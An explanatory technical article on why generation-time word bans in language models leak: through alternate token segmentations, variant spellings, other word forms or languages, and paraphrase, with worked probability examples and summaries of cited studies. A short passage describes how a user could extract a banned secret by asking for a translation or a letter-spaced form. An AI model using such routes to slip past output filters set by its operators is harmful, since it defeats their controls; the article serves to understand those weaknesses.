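# How banned strings leak through alternate tokenizations, spellings and paraphrase

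## What a ban during generation acts on

A language model generates text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece of text is, picking one and appending it to the passage. A ban during generation restricts which pieces can be picked. The people who run the model list banned words or phrases, and the software around the model blocks them. Such bans are easy to set up because they don't require retraining the model, but they leak. A banned word may still appear whole, misspelled, or in another form or language, and sometimes the model expresses its meaning in entirely different words. Whether a rewording counts as a failure depends on why the word was banned.

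### Tokens and their numbers

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of text that each have a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these chunks. Common words tend to be one token, and rarer words two or more. Each number stands for an exact string of characters, including spaces and capitals, so two forms of the same word can have unrelated numbers. OpenAI's older help page *Using logit bias to define token probability* lists 2435 for "time" and 640 for " time" with a space in front.

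In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How do I use logit bias to ban phrases*, a user tried unsuccessfully to stop GPT-3.5 from writing "assume" by blocking two token numbers, but the numbers came from an older model's vocabulary. Another member replied that in the right vocabulary, " assume" is 9855, "assume" without the space is 46151 and " Assume" is 63297, while "Assume" without the space is two tokens, 5733 followed by 3972. Blocking 3972 would also affect "presume", which ends in the same token.

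A segmentation is one way of cutting a string into tokens, and the canonical segmentation is the one the tokenizer produces. The vocabulary usually allows many others because it also contains short fragments and single letters. The tokenizer never produces these other segmentations from a text, but a model picks its tokens one by one and can produce any segmentation. Decoding turns the token numbers back into text by looking up the chunk for each number and joining the chunks in order. Different sequences of numbers can therefore decode to the same word, and a reader of the text cannot tell which sequence the model wrote.

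### Scores and the draw

At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three tokens could follow "Once upon a": " time" with a logit of 6, " midnight" with 3 and " hill" with 2. The softmax would give them probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Software either takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, a manual page for the widely used Transformers library, lists the usual ways to adjust sampling. Temperature makes the draw more or less random, top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities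 add up to at least p.

A ban acts after the model computes its scores and before a token is drawn. The simplest version adds a number, the bias, to the logit of the unwanted token. A bias of −100 on " time" multiplies its weight in the softmax sum by $e^{-100}$, about 4 in 10⁴⁴, and the softmax then gives " midnight" 73.1% and " hill" 26.9%. This rescaling of the remaining tokens' probabilities is called renormalisation.

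Kim and Choi (2026) state in *A balloon effect* that a ban changes which token comes next and, through it, the text that follows, but not the model's internal state at a given point in the text. If the model was heading toward some content, it still is after the ban removes the most direct word for it.

Unlike a ban during generation, a prompt instruction such as "Do not mention Paris" changes the model's state when the model reads it, but nothing enforces it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests such instructions on 2,500 single-word prompts and describes two opposed pressures, one towards the forbidden word and one away from it. When the instruction failed, it had lowered the word's probability much less than when it succeeded, or not at all. The main advantage of a ban during generation is that it does not depend on the model's compliance.

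### Three kinds of ban

A token ban makes chosen tokens impossible or very unlikely at every step, regardless of the preceding text. OpenAI's API accepts a bias between −100 and 100 for each token. According to the API reference, −100 should ban the token, but OpenAI's current help article says that −100 only "strongly discourages" it and that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. The open-source serving program vLLM offers the same setting and limits values to the same range. The Transformers library can also set a token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero.

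A token ban blocks a token regardless of what precedes it, so it handles words of several tokens badly. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Token bans covering 8,000 patterns lowered the writing score of the model Gemma-3-12B to 28 out of 100 and filled its output with repetition, misspellings and broken grammar.

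A sequence ban is meant to avoid this damage by taking the preceding tokens into account. The operator lists a sequence of token numbers, and the software blocks only the last one, and only when it would complete the sequence. In Transformers the general tool is called sequence bias. Hugging Face specifies that the bias applies to the last token when the next token can complete the sequence, and that it always applies to a sequence of length one. Hugging Face also says that sequences listed in a companion tool for "bad words" "will never be selected", but this doesn't guarantee that the corresponding text will never appear. vLLM describes its equivalent more plainly, saying that "only the last token of a corresponding token sequence is not allowed". Its *logits process* compares the most recent tokens with the start of the banned sequence, number by number, and doesn't block the last token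 if there is any difference.

The contributor 22quinn (2025), who moved this feature to vLLM's newer engine, tested it on a small model with the prompt "Hello, my name is". Without a ban, the model introduced itself as a student "at the University of California, Berkeley". Banning "at the" changed this to "at a private school in the city", and also banning "school" changed it to "at a private college in the city". Both bans worked in this test, but in the review of the change, one developer called it useless to ban only the last token. Another, njhill, confirmed that different token sequences can decode to the same words, so the banned string can still occur.

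The leading space causes trouble here too. In Hugging Face's example, a small Qwen model completes "The full name of Donald is Donald" with "John Trump Sr." A bias of −10 on "Trump" changes nothing, because the token in the middle of a sentence is " Trump". When the bias is applied to " Trump" instead, the model writes "John Harper". vLLM tries to prevent this mistake by tokenizing each listed word both with and without a leading space, but it keeps the spaced version only if it has the same number of tokens as the bare one. With a vocabulary like the one in the forum thread, where "Assume" is two tokens and " Assume" is one, a vLLM ban on "Assume" would miss the word wherever a space comes before it. Typing the space into the list would not help, because the code strips it off.

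A string ban checks the decoded text, regardless of which tokens spell it. Both programs have long matched text this way for stop strings, which end the output when a given text appears. Hugging Face's documentation shows that the stop string "stop" matches the tokens "st" and "op", "st" and "opera", or "las" and "topper". To ban a string without ending the output, the software has to backtrack, which means deleting what the model has just written and sampling again from an earlier point. In ExLlamaV2, another program for running models, the operator passes a list of banned strings. The example in its documentation starts from "You can lead a horse to water" and bans "make it drink". The sampler of Paech and colleagues backtracks in the same way and also accepts patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y".

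### Four ways out

There are four ways around a ban on the word "catatonic", and each produces text further from the banned string than the one before.

1. The same string from other tokens. After "cat" the sequence ban blocks "atonic", and the model continues with "at" and "onic". The decoded text contains the banned word, letter for letter. This is a literal leak.
2. A variant spelling. The model writes "catatonnic", or puts a Cyrillic "а" where the Latin "a" should be. The characters differ, but a reader takes it for the same word.
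3. Another word form or language, such as "catatonia" or the German "katatonisch".
4. A paraphrase: "rigid, mute and unresponsive".

A string ban blocks the first way. It also blocks some longer forms by accident, such as "catatonically", which contains the banned string, but it does not block the paraphrase.

How a model responds to a ban depends partly on where in a word the ban applies. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026), a stress test that blocks tokens during generation, blocks only tokens that begin a word. At that point the model can still switch to a synonym or a circumlocution. According to the paper, blocking a token in the middle of a word merely corrupts the spelling. This is a problem for sequence bans, which by design don't act until a word is nearly finished. In programming code, even a block at the start of a word can leave the model without an alternative, because a required keyword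 such as "return" has no synonym.

### What people use bans for

The best documented use of bans is to control style. In 2,000 stories by Gemma-3-12B, Paech and colleagues found the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as in human writing, and the combination "heart hammered ribs" about 1,200 times as often. Bans on profanity are older. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, from the first months of GPT-3, describes how the text game AI Dungeon kept lists of tokens from inappropriate words and applied them according to the player's settings, with some tokens banned in every mode. An operator may also want to block a client's name, a password or a patient's address. Other bans are meant to prevent copying, such as a setting in Transformers that forbids any run of n tokens that already occurs in the prompt.

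A style ban is meant to produce a paraphrase. Someone who bans "voice barely above a whisper" wants the character to speak softly in other words, and someone who bans "Elara" will accept a heroine called Nadia. OpenAI's help article gives a similar example, in which a sentence about making soup may end in "saucepan" when "pot" is discouraged. But a secrecy ban fails if the model paraphrases the secret. A hospital that blocks a patient's name gains little if the model writes "the mayor's eldest daughter" instead. Hugging Face's example of the copying setting falls between these cases. Alice says that she loves cats, and without the setting Bob repeats her sentence. When the setting forbids two-token runs from the prompt, he answers "My cats are very cute", which changes the wording but expresses much the same opinion.

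Whether a banned string appears is a separate question from whether the ban serves its purpose. The string can appear harmlessly, as when "stop" turns up inside "stopper", but more often the string is absent and the text still conveys its meaning. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happened using the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on a card. It tested two models on 194 Italian cards. With a ban that checked each finished word and backtracked, 96.4% of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions had no violations. Gemma then had to guess the word from the description alone. The word's first token was among its ten likeliest in 17.0% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the only restraint was an instruction in the prompt. With the other model, gpt-oss-20b, as the guesser, the figures were 8.8% and 3.6%. These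 rates are low by human standards, but the ban did not lower them. That suits a Taboo player, but someone who banned the words to hide the subject would have had almost no protection despite the high compliance rate.

### Leaks that nobody asks for, and leaks on request

Some leaks follow ordinary requests, because the model itself tends to produce the banned word or a related one. This tendency can be strong. In the Taboo experiment, only 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions kept to the rules of the game when nothing forbade the words on the card.

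Kim and Choi gave models a trait, for example with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) declaring a love of snails, and then asked them only to continue a list, such as one of three-digit numbers. They then banned all the symbols the list needed, such as digits. The name of the trait appeared more often than in a neutral model in 240 of 384 combinations of trait, list format and model. With digits banned, "snail" made up 1.9% of the list items from one Qwen model. Banning the name as well moved the excess to fragments beginning with "sna" or "sn", at 2.6%. Also banning "sna" left the excess in fragments beginning with "sn", such as "snill" and "snoo", at 2.4%.

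Words of related meaning hardly gained in these runs. Their share of the excess had a median of zero and never passed 2%. The task probably explains the contrast with "school" giving way to "college", since a half-finished sentence favours words that fit its meaning, while a list of numbers doesn't favour synonyms in this way. The models were also small, with three and four billion parameters, so the order in which the workarounds appear may well differ for larger models and ordinary prose.

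Other leaks happen because a user's prompt asks for them. The request can be innocent, such as "Write an essay about tapestries" to a model with a style ban on "tapestry". Paech and colleagues allow for this with an adjustable ban strength. Below the maximum, a banned word still gets through when the prompt makes it probable enough. This suits a style ban, which is meant to stop unprompted overuse. A secrecy ban with the same setting would fail against the people it is meant to stop, because asking directly about the secret makes the banned word probable. Such a user can also ask for a disguised form, such as a translation or a name with a full stop between the letters. Tests on ordinary prompts measure how often a ban leaks without such requests, but they don't establish the most a determined user can extract.

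## Where the probability goes when a token is blocked

### Dividing by what is left

Blocking a token takes its weight out of the softmax sum and leaves every other weight $e^{z_i}$ as it was. If the blocked tokens had a combined probability of $B$, the sum shrinks to $1-B$ of its old size, and the probability of each remaining token becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1-B}$$

Blocking a token multiplies the probability of every remaining token by the same factor, so a good synonym gains no more in proportion than a typo. The factor depends only on the blocked token's probability. Blocking a token with a probability of 50% doubles the other probabilities, and blocking one with a probability of 99% multiplies them by 100.

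A finite bias leaves some probability behind. Adding $b$ to a token's logit multiplies its weight by $e^b$, so its odds (the ratio of its probability to that of everything else) change by the same factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A bias of −2 lowers a token's probability from 90% to 55%, and a bias of −10 lowers it to 0.04%. *CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses biases of varying strength to discourage words such as "Wait" in a model's written reasoning. Its softer penalty grows with each new occurrence and approaches −10, which multiplies a token's relative weight by about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

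Suppose that after "Once upon a", a model gives " time" a probability of 0.90, " Time" 0.03, the fragment " t" 0.02, " midsummer" 0.01 and all other tokens together 0.04. Blocking " time" removes 0.90, and renormalisation divides the remaining probabilities by 0.10, which gives " Time" 0.30, " t" 0.20, " midsummer" 0.10 and the others 0.40. If "ime" follows " t" with a probability of 0.95, the banned word still appears in 19% of texts (0.20 × 0.95), and its capitalised form appears in another 30%. The ban therefore reduces the word's total frequency, counting both forms, only from 94.9% to 49%.

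The sampling settings also affect which token replaces " time". With " time" banned, greedy decoding would always write "Once upon a Time", as long as no other remaining token is more likely than " Time". Top-p sampling at 0.9 would normally never draw " t", because " time" alone reaches the 0.9 threshold. If the software applies the ban before top-p, " t" can be drawn.

The freed probability can also go to a harmless continuation. In an example on OpenAI's older help page, blocking "time" with and without the leading space led the model to continue "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", which is the opening of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" rather than of a fairy tale.

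### One step at a time, or the whole text

An operator who bans a string presumably wants the model to produce its usual texts, except those containing the string, in the same relative proportions as before. In probability theory, this is called conditioning on the string's absence. One way to do it is to generate complete texts and discard any that contain the string. A ban during generation works token by token, which produces a different distribution of texts.

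*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) compares conditioning with step-by-step blocking, using a model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability. AA, AB, BA and BB each have a probability of 1/4. If AA is banned, conditioning gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. Step-by-step blocking doesn't change the first letter's probabilities, so half of the texts still start with A. These must all continue with B, so AB has a probability of 1/2, while BA and BB stay at 1/4.

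The distortion is worse when AB was unlikely before the ban. If B followed A with a probability of 0.0001, AB should have a probability of about one in 10,000. Step-by-step blocking would still give it a probability of one half, about 5,000 times too high, because the model generates A before the ban has any effect.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. If $\alpha_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$, which is $1-B$ at that step, then a permitted text $w$ with original probability $P(w)$ comes out with probability

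$$q(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T}$$

Conditioning divides the probability of every permitted text by the same number. Step-by-step blocking divides it by the product of the probabilities left unblocked at each step. This product differs between texts, so a text gains most when it matches the banned string until the final token. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be 1. Conditioning gives 001, 010 and 100 a probability of 1/3 each. Step-by-step blocking gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, because 100 contains two forced digits and the others only one.

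In real text, a constraint often forces the model to change direction in the middle of a word. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) considers a rule against words of more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then the only sensible continuation is forbidden. It could have written "loan" instead of starting "mortgage". The total probability of the allowed tokens drops sharply at such a point, and renormalisation scales up whatever is left.

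*Decoding-Level Taboo* measured how much damage mid-word blocking can do, though it blocked much more heavily than any word ban. Blocking the two most likely tokens at every step inside a word cut accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B scored 1% with mid-word blocking but 81% when the blocks fell at the starts of words.

The invented example shows how a ban can produce misspellings. Suppose the operator notices the leak and also blocks "ime" after " t". The table compares the two bans with conditioning on the absence of lower-case "time", ignoring any later text.

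| Continuation of "Once upon a" | No ban | " time" blocked | "ime" after " t" also blocked | Conditioning on the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " time" as one token | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| " t" + "ime" | 1.9% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| " t" + anything else | 0.1% | 1% | 20% | 1.2% |
| " Time" | 3% | 30% | 30% | 37% |
| " midsummer" | 1% | 10% | 10% | 12.3% |
| All others | 4% | 40% | 40% | 49.4% |

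With both blocks in place, the model starts a fifth of the texts with " t" and has to finish the word some other way, perhaps as "tyme". Without a ban, it would write such a misspelling in one text in a thousand, and conditioning would raise that only to about one in 80. Melcer and colleagues saw many misspellings of this kind when they banned single letters. However, conditioning doesn't prevent " Time", which becomes more common than under either token ban, because conditioning preserves the proportions among the permitted texts, and these include any variant the ban doesn't cover.

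To measure the distortion, Melcer and colleagues simulated a model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. They banned various sets of the 27 possible strings, drew 10,000 samples for each set and calculated the KL divergence from the ideal distribution, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. With nothing banned, the divergence was 0.0014, which is sampling noise. Blocking AAA step by step raised it to 0.0075. Banning AAA and CCC gave 0.0155, but banning AAA and AAC, which share their first two letters, gave 0.0429.

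The highest figure, 0.3836, came from banning every string that starts with A except AAC. A third of the samples start with A, and all of them must end as AAC, although its fair share is only one in 19. Yet banning all strings except AAA and BAA caused no distortion, because the two remaining strings are in matching positions. Distortion therefore depends more on how the banned strings cluster than on how many there are. Strings in word lists tend to cluster because the forms of a word usually share their beginning.

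The distortion is negligible at most steps of ordinary prose. Reddy and colleagues show that each step adds $\log(1/\alpha_t)$ to the KL divergence between the restricted and the original model, and $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 wherever the banned word was already unlikely. The distortion is concentrated at the few steps where the word was likely.

### What the mask leaves in place

At each step the model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state $h_t$. A fixed matrix $W$ turns this state into the logits, and only then does the software add the bias. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, slightly simplified,

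$$\tilde{z}_t = W h_t + b_t$$

The mask $b_t$ does not enter into $h_t$, so a ban blocks an output but leaves the model's internal state at that point unchanged, as Kim and Choi noted.

From the next step on, the state also depends on the substitute token, which the model processes like any other text. The substitute can lead the model away from the banned word, as when " midnight" led to Poe, or it can lead the model to complete the word, as when " t" leads to "ime".

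How much of the content survives when a token is blocked depends on the model. In the main experiments of *Decoding-Level Taboo*, the mildest setting blocked the single most likely token whenever the model was about to start a word. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B still solved 93% of the mathematics problems it could solve without blocking, and its reasoning mostly held even though its wording changed almost throughout. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B solved only 16% of the problems it could solve without blocking, and many of its failures were endless repetitions.

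Candussio and colleagues also showed the descriptions from their Taboo experiment to eight human guessers. They guessed the target word 38.1% of the time when a ban during generation kept out the forbidden words, and 23.4% of the time when an instruction in the prompt did. One suggested explanation is that instructed models become overcautious and say little, while a ban pushes them towards precise paraphrases. The sample was small, but model guessers also did better with the ban in most conditions.

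### Why an instruction is a different intervention

Much of the research on suppressed words concerns instructions such as "Do not mention white bears". The example comes from a psychology experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They combined 17 concepts with 136 contexts, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and ran each context in five versions, which left the concept out, asked for it, forbade it by name, forbade a description of it, or forbade something unrelated such as flowers. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the model's hidden states whether a concept is present.

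The probe score in an early layer, averaged over all token positions, was 0.16 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.79 when it forbade the concept and 0.76 when it asked for it. The gap between forbidden and absent was 2.1 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Part of this gap is expected because the average includes the positions where the model reads the forbidden name. At the last position alone, the largest gap was 0.28, or 0.72 standard deviations, and it shrank in deeper layers. Forbidding only a description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", also raised the scores, by up to 0.53, but a description puts the concept into the prompt too.

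The evidence that the forbidden concept affected the model's writing is much weaker. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that no output under suppression named the concept, but they had excluded outputs that did. The direct suppression sample has 375 outputs instead of 408, so the model may have named the concept in around 8% of outputs. The remaining outputs were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than outputs from prompts that didn't mention it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale (d = 0.23). Asking for the concept raised similarity by 0.120, and forbidding something unrelated raised it by about 0.024, twice as much as forbidding the concept itself. The small shift could therefore be a general effect of prohibitions.

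Other studies also found that a forbidden concept stays active inside the model, but they differ on whether this affects the output. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models and found that the forbidden word was generally more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such difference. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of the word having just appeared. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested represented a word more strongly than baseline even when told not to think about it. In Anthropic's Opus 4 and 4.1, the trace of a word they were told to think about faded by the final layer, so it could no longer affect the output.

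None of these figures measures what the model still represents about a word when a mask blocks it. The probes partly detect the effect of the instruction, which puts the concept into the prompt. A mask adds nothing to the text, so anything the model represents about a masked word comes from the prompt and what it has already written.

Because an instruction changes the hidden states, it can also change how much probability a mask has to move. Reddy and colleagues use context in this way to improve answers that must follow a strict format. They let the model write an unrestricted draft first, then apply the same mask with the draft in context, which makes the permitted tokens more likely. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%.

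An instruction to avoid a word can have a similar effect when the model follows it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, for prompts that strongly called for the forbidden word, a successful instruction lowered the average probability of its first token from 0.93 to 0.22. At these values, masking that token would multiply the probabilities of the alternatives by about 14 without the instruction and by only 1.3 with it. When the instruction failed, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.86, and a mask would still multiply the alternatives' probabilities by about seven. In 27% of all failures, naming the word made it more likely, so a mask would have more probability to redistribute than it would without the instruction.

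## The same string from different tokens

In the invented "Once upon a" example, the ban on " time" allowed a literal leak because the model could still write " t" and then "ime". Almost every word can be split into tokens in many such ways. Models normally give these alternatives very little probability, but they can start to matter once a ban blocks the usual tokenization.

### How many ways there are to write a word

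Decoded text doesn't show where one token ended and the next began. The tokens "ban" and "ned" decode to "banned", and so do "b", "an" and "ned". *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for adapting tokenizers to individual languages, describes decoding as non-injective, which means that different inputs can have the same output. Software that encodes a text and decodes the result gets the original text back, but if it decodes a model's tokens and encodes the result, it may get different tokens from the ones the model wrote.

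A short calculation gives the number of segmentations. Let $N(i)$ be the number of ways to cut the first $i$ characters of a string into tokens. There is one way to cut nothing, so $N(0)=1$. The last token in any segmentation of the first $i$ characters ends at position $i$ and starts right after some earlier position $j$, and the characters before it have $N(j)$ segmentations of their own. Adding these up over all the tokens that fit gives

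$$N(i)=\sum_{\substack{0\le j<i\\ s_{j+1}\ldots s_i\,\in\, V}} N(j)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $s_{j+1}\ldots s_i$ is the stretch of text that the last token covers.

Take the word "banned" and a small vocabulary with all of its single letters plus "ban", "an", "ned", "ed" and "banned".

| Text so far | Tokens that can end here | Segmentations |
|---|---|---|
| b | b | 1 |
| ba | a | 1 |
| ban | n, an, ban | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
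| bann | n | 3 |
| banne | e | 3 |
| banned | d, ed, ned, banned | 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10 |

The vocabulary has three ways to write "ban" (the whole chunk, "b" + "an", or three letters) and three ways to write "ned" (the whole chunk, "n" + "ed", or three letters). These combine into nine ways to write "banned", and the single token for the whole word makes ten. An operator who blocks only that token leaves the other nine available. Also blocking the sequence "ban" + "ned" still leaves eight.

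A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps between characters, and a segmentation either cuts at each gap or doesn't. A string can therefore have at most $2^{n-1}$ segmentations, and it has that many only if every substring is a token. The limit is 32 for "banned", 256 for "catatonic" and 524,288 for a twenty-character phrase. With real vocabularies, the number is lower but still large. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts it in the hundreds for "Hello, world".

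A leading space allows more segmentations. Suppose the small vocabulary also has a single-space token, " b", " ban" and " banned". Each of the ten segmentations can then either follow a separate space or begin with a token that includes the space, so " banned" has twenty segmentations. Blocking the tokens "banned" and " banned" leaves eighteen.

A token ban could in principle block every segmentation of "banned", but it would also stop the model from writing some other words. It would have to block at least one token in every segmentation, including the one made entirely of single letters, so it would have to block a single letter. For the version without a space, blocking "b", "ban" and "banned" is enough, because every segmentation starts with one of these. But the model then can't write "b" in any other word either. With a real vocabulary, it could still use longer tokens that contain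 a "b" and would lose only the words that need the single-letter token.

The probability that a model writes a string $s$ is the sum over all of its segmentations:

$$P(s)=\sum_{t\,:\,\mathrm{decode}(t)=s} P(t)$$

A ban on one segmentation removes one term from this sum. Vieira and colleagues point out that people usually compute only the term for the canonical segmentation and treat it as the probability of the string. If the canonical segmentation is banned, a leak risk estimated this way falls to zero, because the calculation omits the other segmentations that can still produce the word.

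### The segmentation that the tokenizer picks

Most current language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. To build one, developers split a large collection of text into bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. The tokenizer stores these merges in the order it learned them. To encode a new text, it starts from single bytes and repeatedly applies the earliest merge on the list that fits, until none does. The resulting sequence of tokens is called the canonical segmentation.

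Suppose a tokenizer learned five merges in this order: "a" + "n", "b" + "an", "e" + "d", "n" + "ed" and "ban" + "ned". It would turn "b a n n e d" into "b an n e d", then "ban n e d", "ban n ed", "ban ned" and finally "banned". These merges give exactly the small vocabulary above, and the whole-word token is the canonical segmentation.

The tokenizer's choice is often hard to guess. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are also tokens and look like a more natural split. When Vieira and colleagues decoded "Th" + "inging" and encoded the result again, they got three tokens instead of two: "T", "hing" and "ing". The canonical segmentation is therefore not always the shortest. It also doesn't have to follow the parts of a word. Meister and colleagues give the example of the German "Rathaus" (city hall), made up of "Rat" and "haus". A tokenizer trained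 mostly on English merges "t" and "h" early, because "th" is so common in English, and can then never produce "Rat" + "haus". A model can still generate those two tokens in a row. Someone who sets up a sequence ban by guessing the tokens may therefore block a sequence that the tokenizer never produces and leave the canonical one unblocked.

Vieira and colleagues prove a simple test for whether a token sequence is canonical. The sequence passes if and only if every pair of neighbouring tokens passes on its own:

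$$t_1\ldots t_m \text{ is canonical} \iff \mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(t_i\,t_{i+1}))=t_i\,t_{i+1} \text{ for every } i<m$$

All nine alternative segmentations of "banned" fail this test. Splitting "ban" into three letters fails because the tokenizer would merge "a" + "n" into "an", and "b" + "an" fails because the tokenizer would merge it into "ban". In the second half, "e" + "d" and "n" + "ed" fail for the same reason. The only remaining segmentation, "ban" + "ned", fails because the tokenizer would merge the two halves into the whole word. Each check involves only two tokens, so software can run it while the model writes and force canonical output.

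The proof assumes pure byte-pair encoding. Real tokenizers usually split the text at spaces and punctuation first, which causes a few exceptions. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps two newlines in a row as separate tokens when more text follows, as in "Hi," + newline + newline + "I", but merges them into one token at the end of a text. The pair test doesn't use the text after the pair, so it gets one of these cases wrong. Vieira and colleagues handled such cases with a small list of overrides.

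### What models do when nothing is blocked

A model's training text contains only canonical segmentations, so the model rarely produces any others while the canonical tokens are available. It can always produce them, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) tested whether a model uses alternate tokenizations when they are allowed. Their method makes a model choose from a fixed list, such as the names of software tools. It stores the list in a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. The trie works on characters, so it accepts any tokens that spell a listed name. For example, "medical_billing" can come from "med", "ical" and "_billing". They compared it with an older kind of trie that stores only the canonical tokens for each name. Qwen3-8B made 100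 selections under each constraint from each of four lists, which had 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 names. It wrote the same tokens under both constraints in all 400 cases.

Xu and Bouyarmane treat this as evidence about their own benchmarks, not as a guarantee. Even if the 400 cases were a random sample, zero exceptions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. The model also used greedy decoding, so a non-canonical tokenization would have appeared only if one of its tokens had the highest probability at some step. The constraint was a list of permitted strings, which always left the canonical tokenization available, whereas a ban blocks it.

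Random sampling does produce exceptions. Vieira and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B predicts real text better, by 1.4 bits per text, when it can produce only canonical segmentations. They derive that this gain equals $-\log_2 Z$, where $Z$ is the share of freely generated texts that are entirely canonical. That puts $Z$ at about 38%, so more than half of the model's texts had at least one non-canonical pair.

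A single odd pair of tokens disqualifies a whole text, which can be hundreds of tokens long, so disqualified texts can be common even though each particular pair is rare. Many of the pairs are only whitespace. The most frequent one in Llama-3.1-8B was a doubled wide space of the kind used in Chinese and Japanese typography, which appeared in about 1 in 100 texts. GPT-2 small produced " normal" + "ized" about once in 1,700 texts, and GPT-2 large produced " cancel" + "ed" about once in 2,500. Vieira and colleagues found no clear pattern in which words are affected.

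The canonical segmentation is less dominant in unusual text. One of the paper's examples is the opening of a Wikipedia article about the actor Robert Boulter, with long runs of line breaks and stray symbols such as "@-@". GPT-2 gave the canonical segmentation only 2.7% of the total probability of all segmentations of this passage, so counting it alone would understate the string's probability by a factor of nearly 40. Three other segmentations were more likely. Most of the differences were in the spaces, line breaks and symbols, but one of the less likely alternatives also split " starring" into " star" and "ring".

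### What models do when the usual tokens are blocked

If a whole-word token has a probability of 95%, blocking it raises the probability of a fragment that leads to the same word from 0.1% to 2%. That is still low for a single occurrence, but an operator who blocks the word in thousands of conversations would see it regularly.

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, studied a related case, in which an instruction discourages the model from repeating a word. They put square brackets around a random 5% of the words in news articles of 100 to 600 words, skipping very common words such as "the". They told the models to replace each bracketed word and copy everything else. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, had between 270 million and 30 billion parameters, and made more than 11,000 attempts in total.

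In each attempt, the model could replace the word, copy it with the same tokens, or write it with different tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues call the last outcome a phantom edit, and they found it in every model family and at every size they tested. The single token "unbelievable" came back as "un", "bel" and "ievable". "Jubilee" changed from "Jub" + "ilee" to "J" + "ub" + "ilee", "HIV" split into "H" and "IV", and "rights" into "right" and "s". In other cases the word stayed in one piece, but the model replaced a token that had a leading space with one that didn't, or put a separate space or newline token before the word.

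In about 78% of Gemma3-4B's phantom edits, the number of tokens stayed the same. It rose in 19.7% and fell in 2.3%, so when the number changed, the model had usually split the word into more pieces.

However, most of these cases are probably not new segmentations. In 72.2% of the phantom edits, a single token replaced another single token, and two different tokens can't normally spell the same characters. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute this group mainly to pairs such as "February" and " February", which count as the same word only because the comparison ignores the space. These are different strings, each with its own canonical segmentation. At most 27.8% of the phantom edits can therefore involve splitting a word differently, and some of those only added a space or newline token.

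The brackets may have caused many of the space changes. In an ordinary sentence the token usually includes the space before the word, as in " February", but in "[February]" the word directly follows a bracket, so its token has no leading space. If the word follows a space in one of the two texts and a bracket in the other, its token ID changes even though the model only copied the word. The brackets can also change the number of tokens. In the forum example with "assume", the capitalised word was two tokens without a leading space and one token with it.

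Ayoobi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the model "believes" it has replaced the word because the token numbers have changed, and doesn't recognise that the text is the same. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it records only the input and output tokens, and a model that failed to follow the instruction and copied the word would produce the same record. A comparison with the unmarked words would help to separate the two explanations. The model wasn't told to replace those words, so if it splits them into different tokens just as often, a mistaken belief about editing isn't the cause of the phantom edits.

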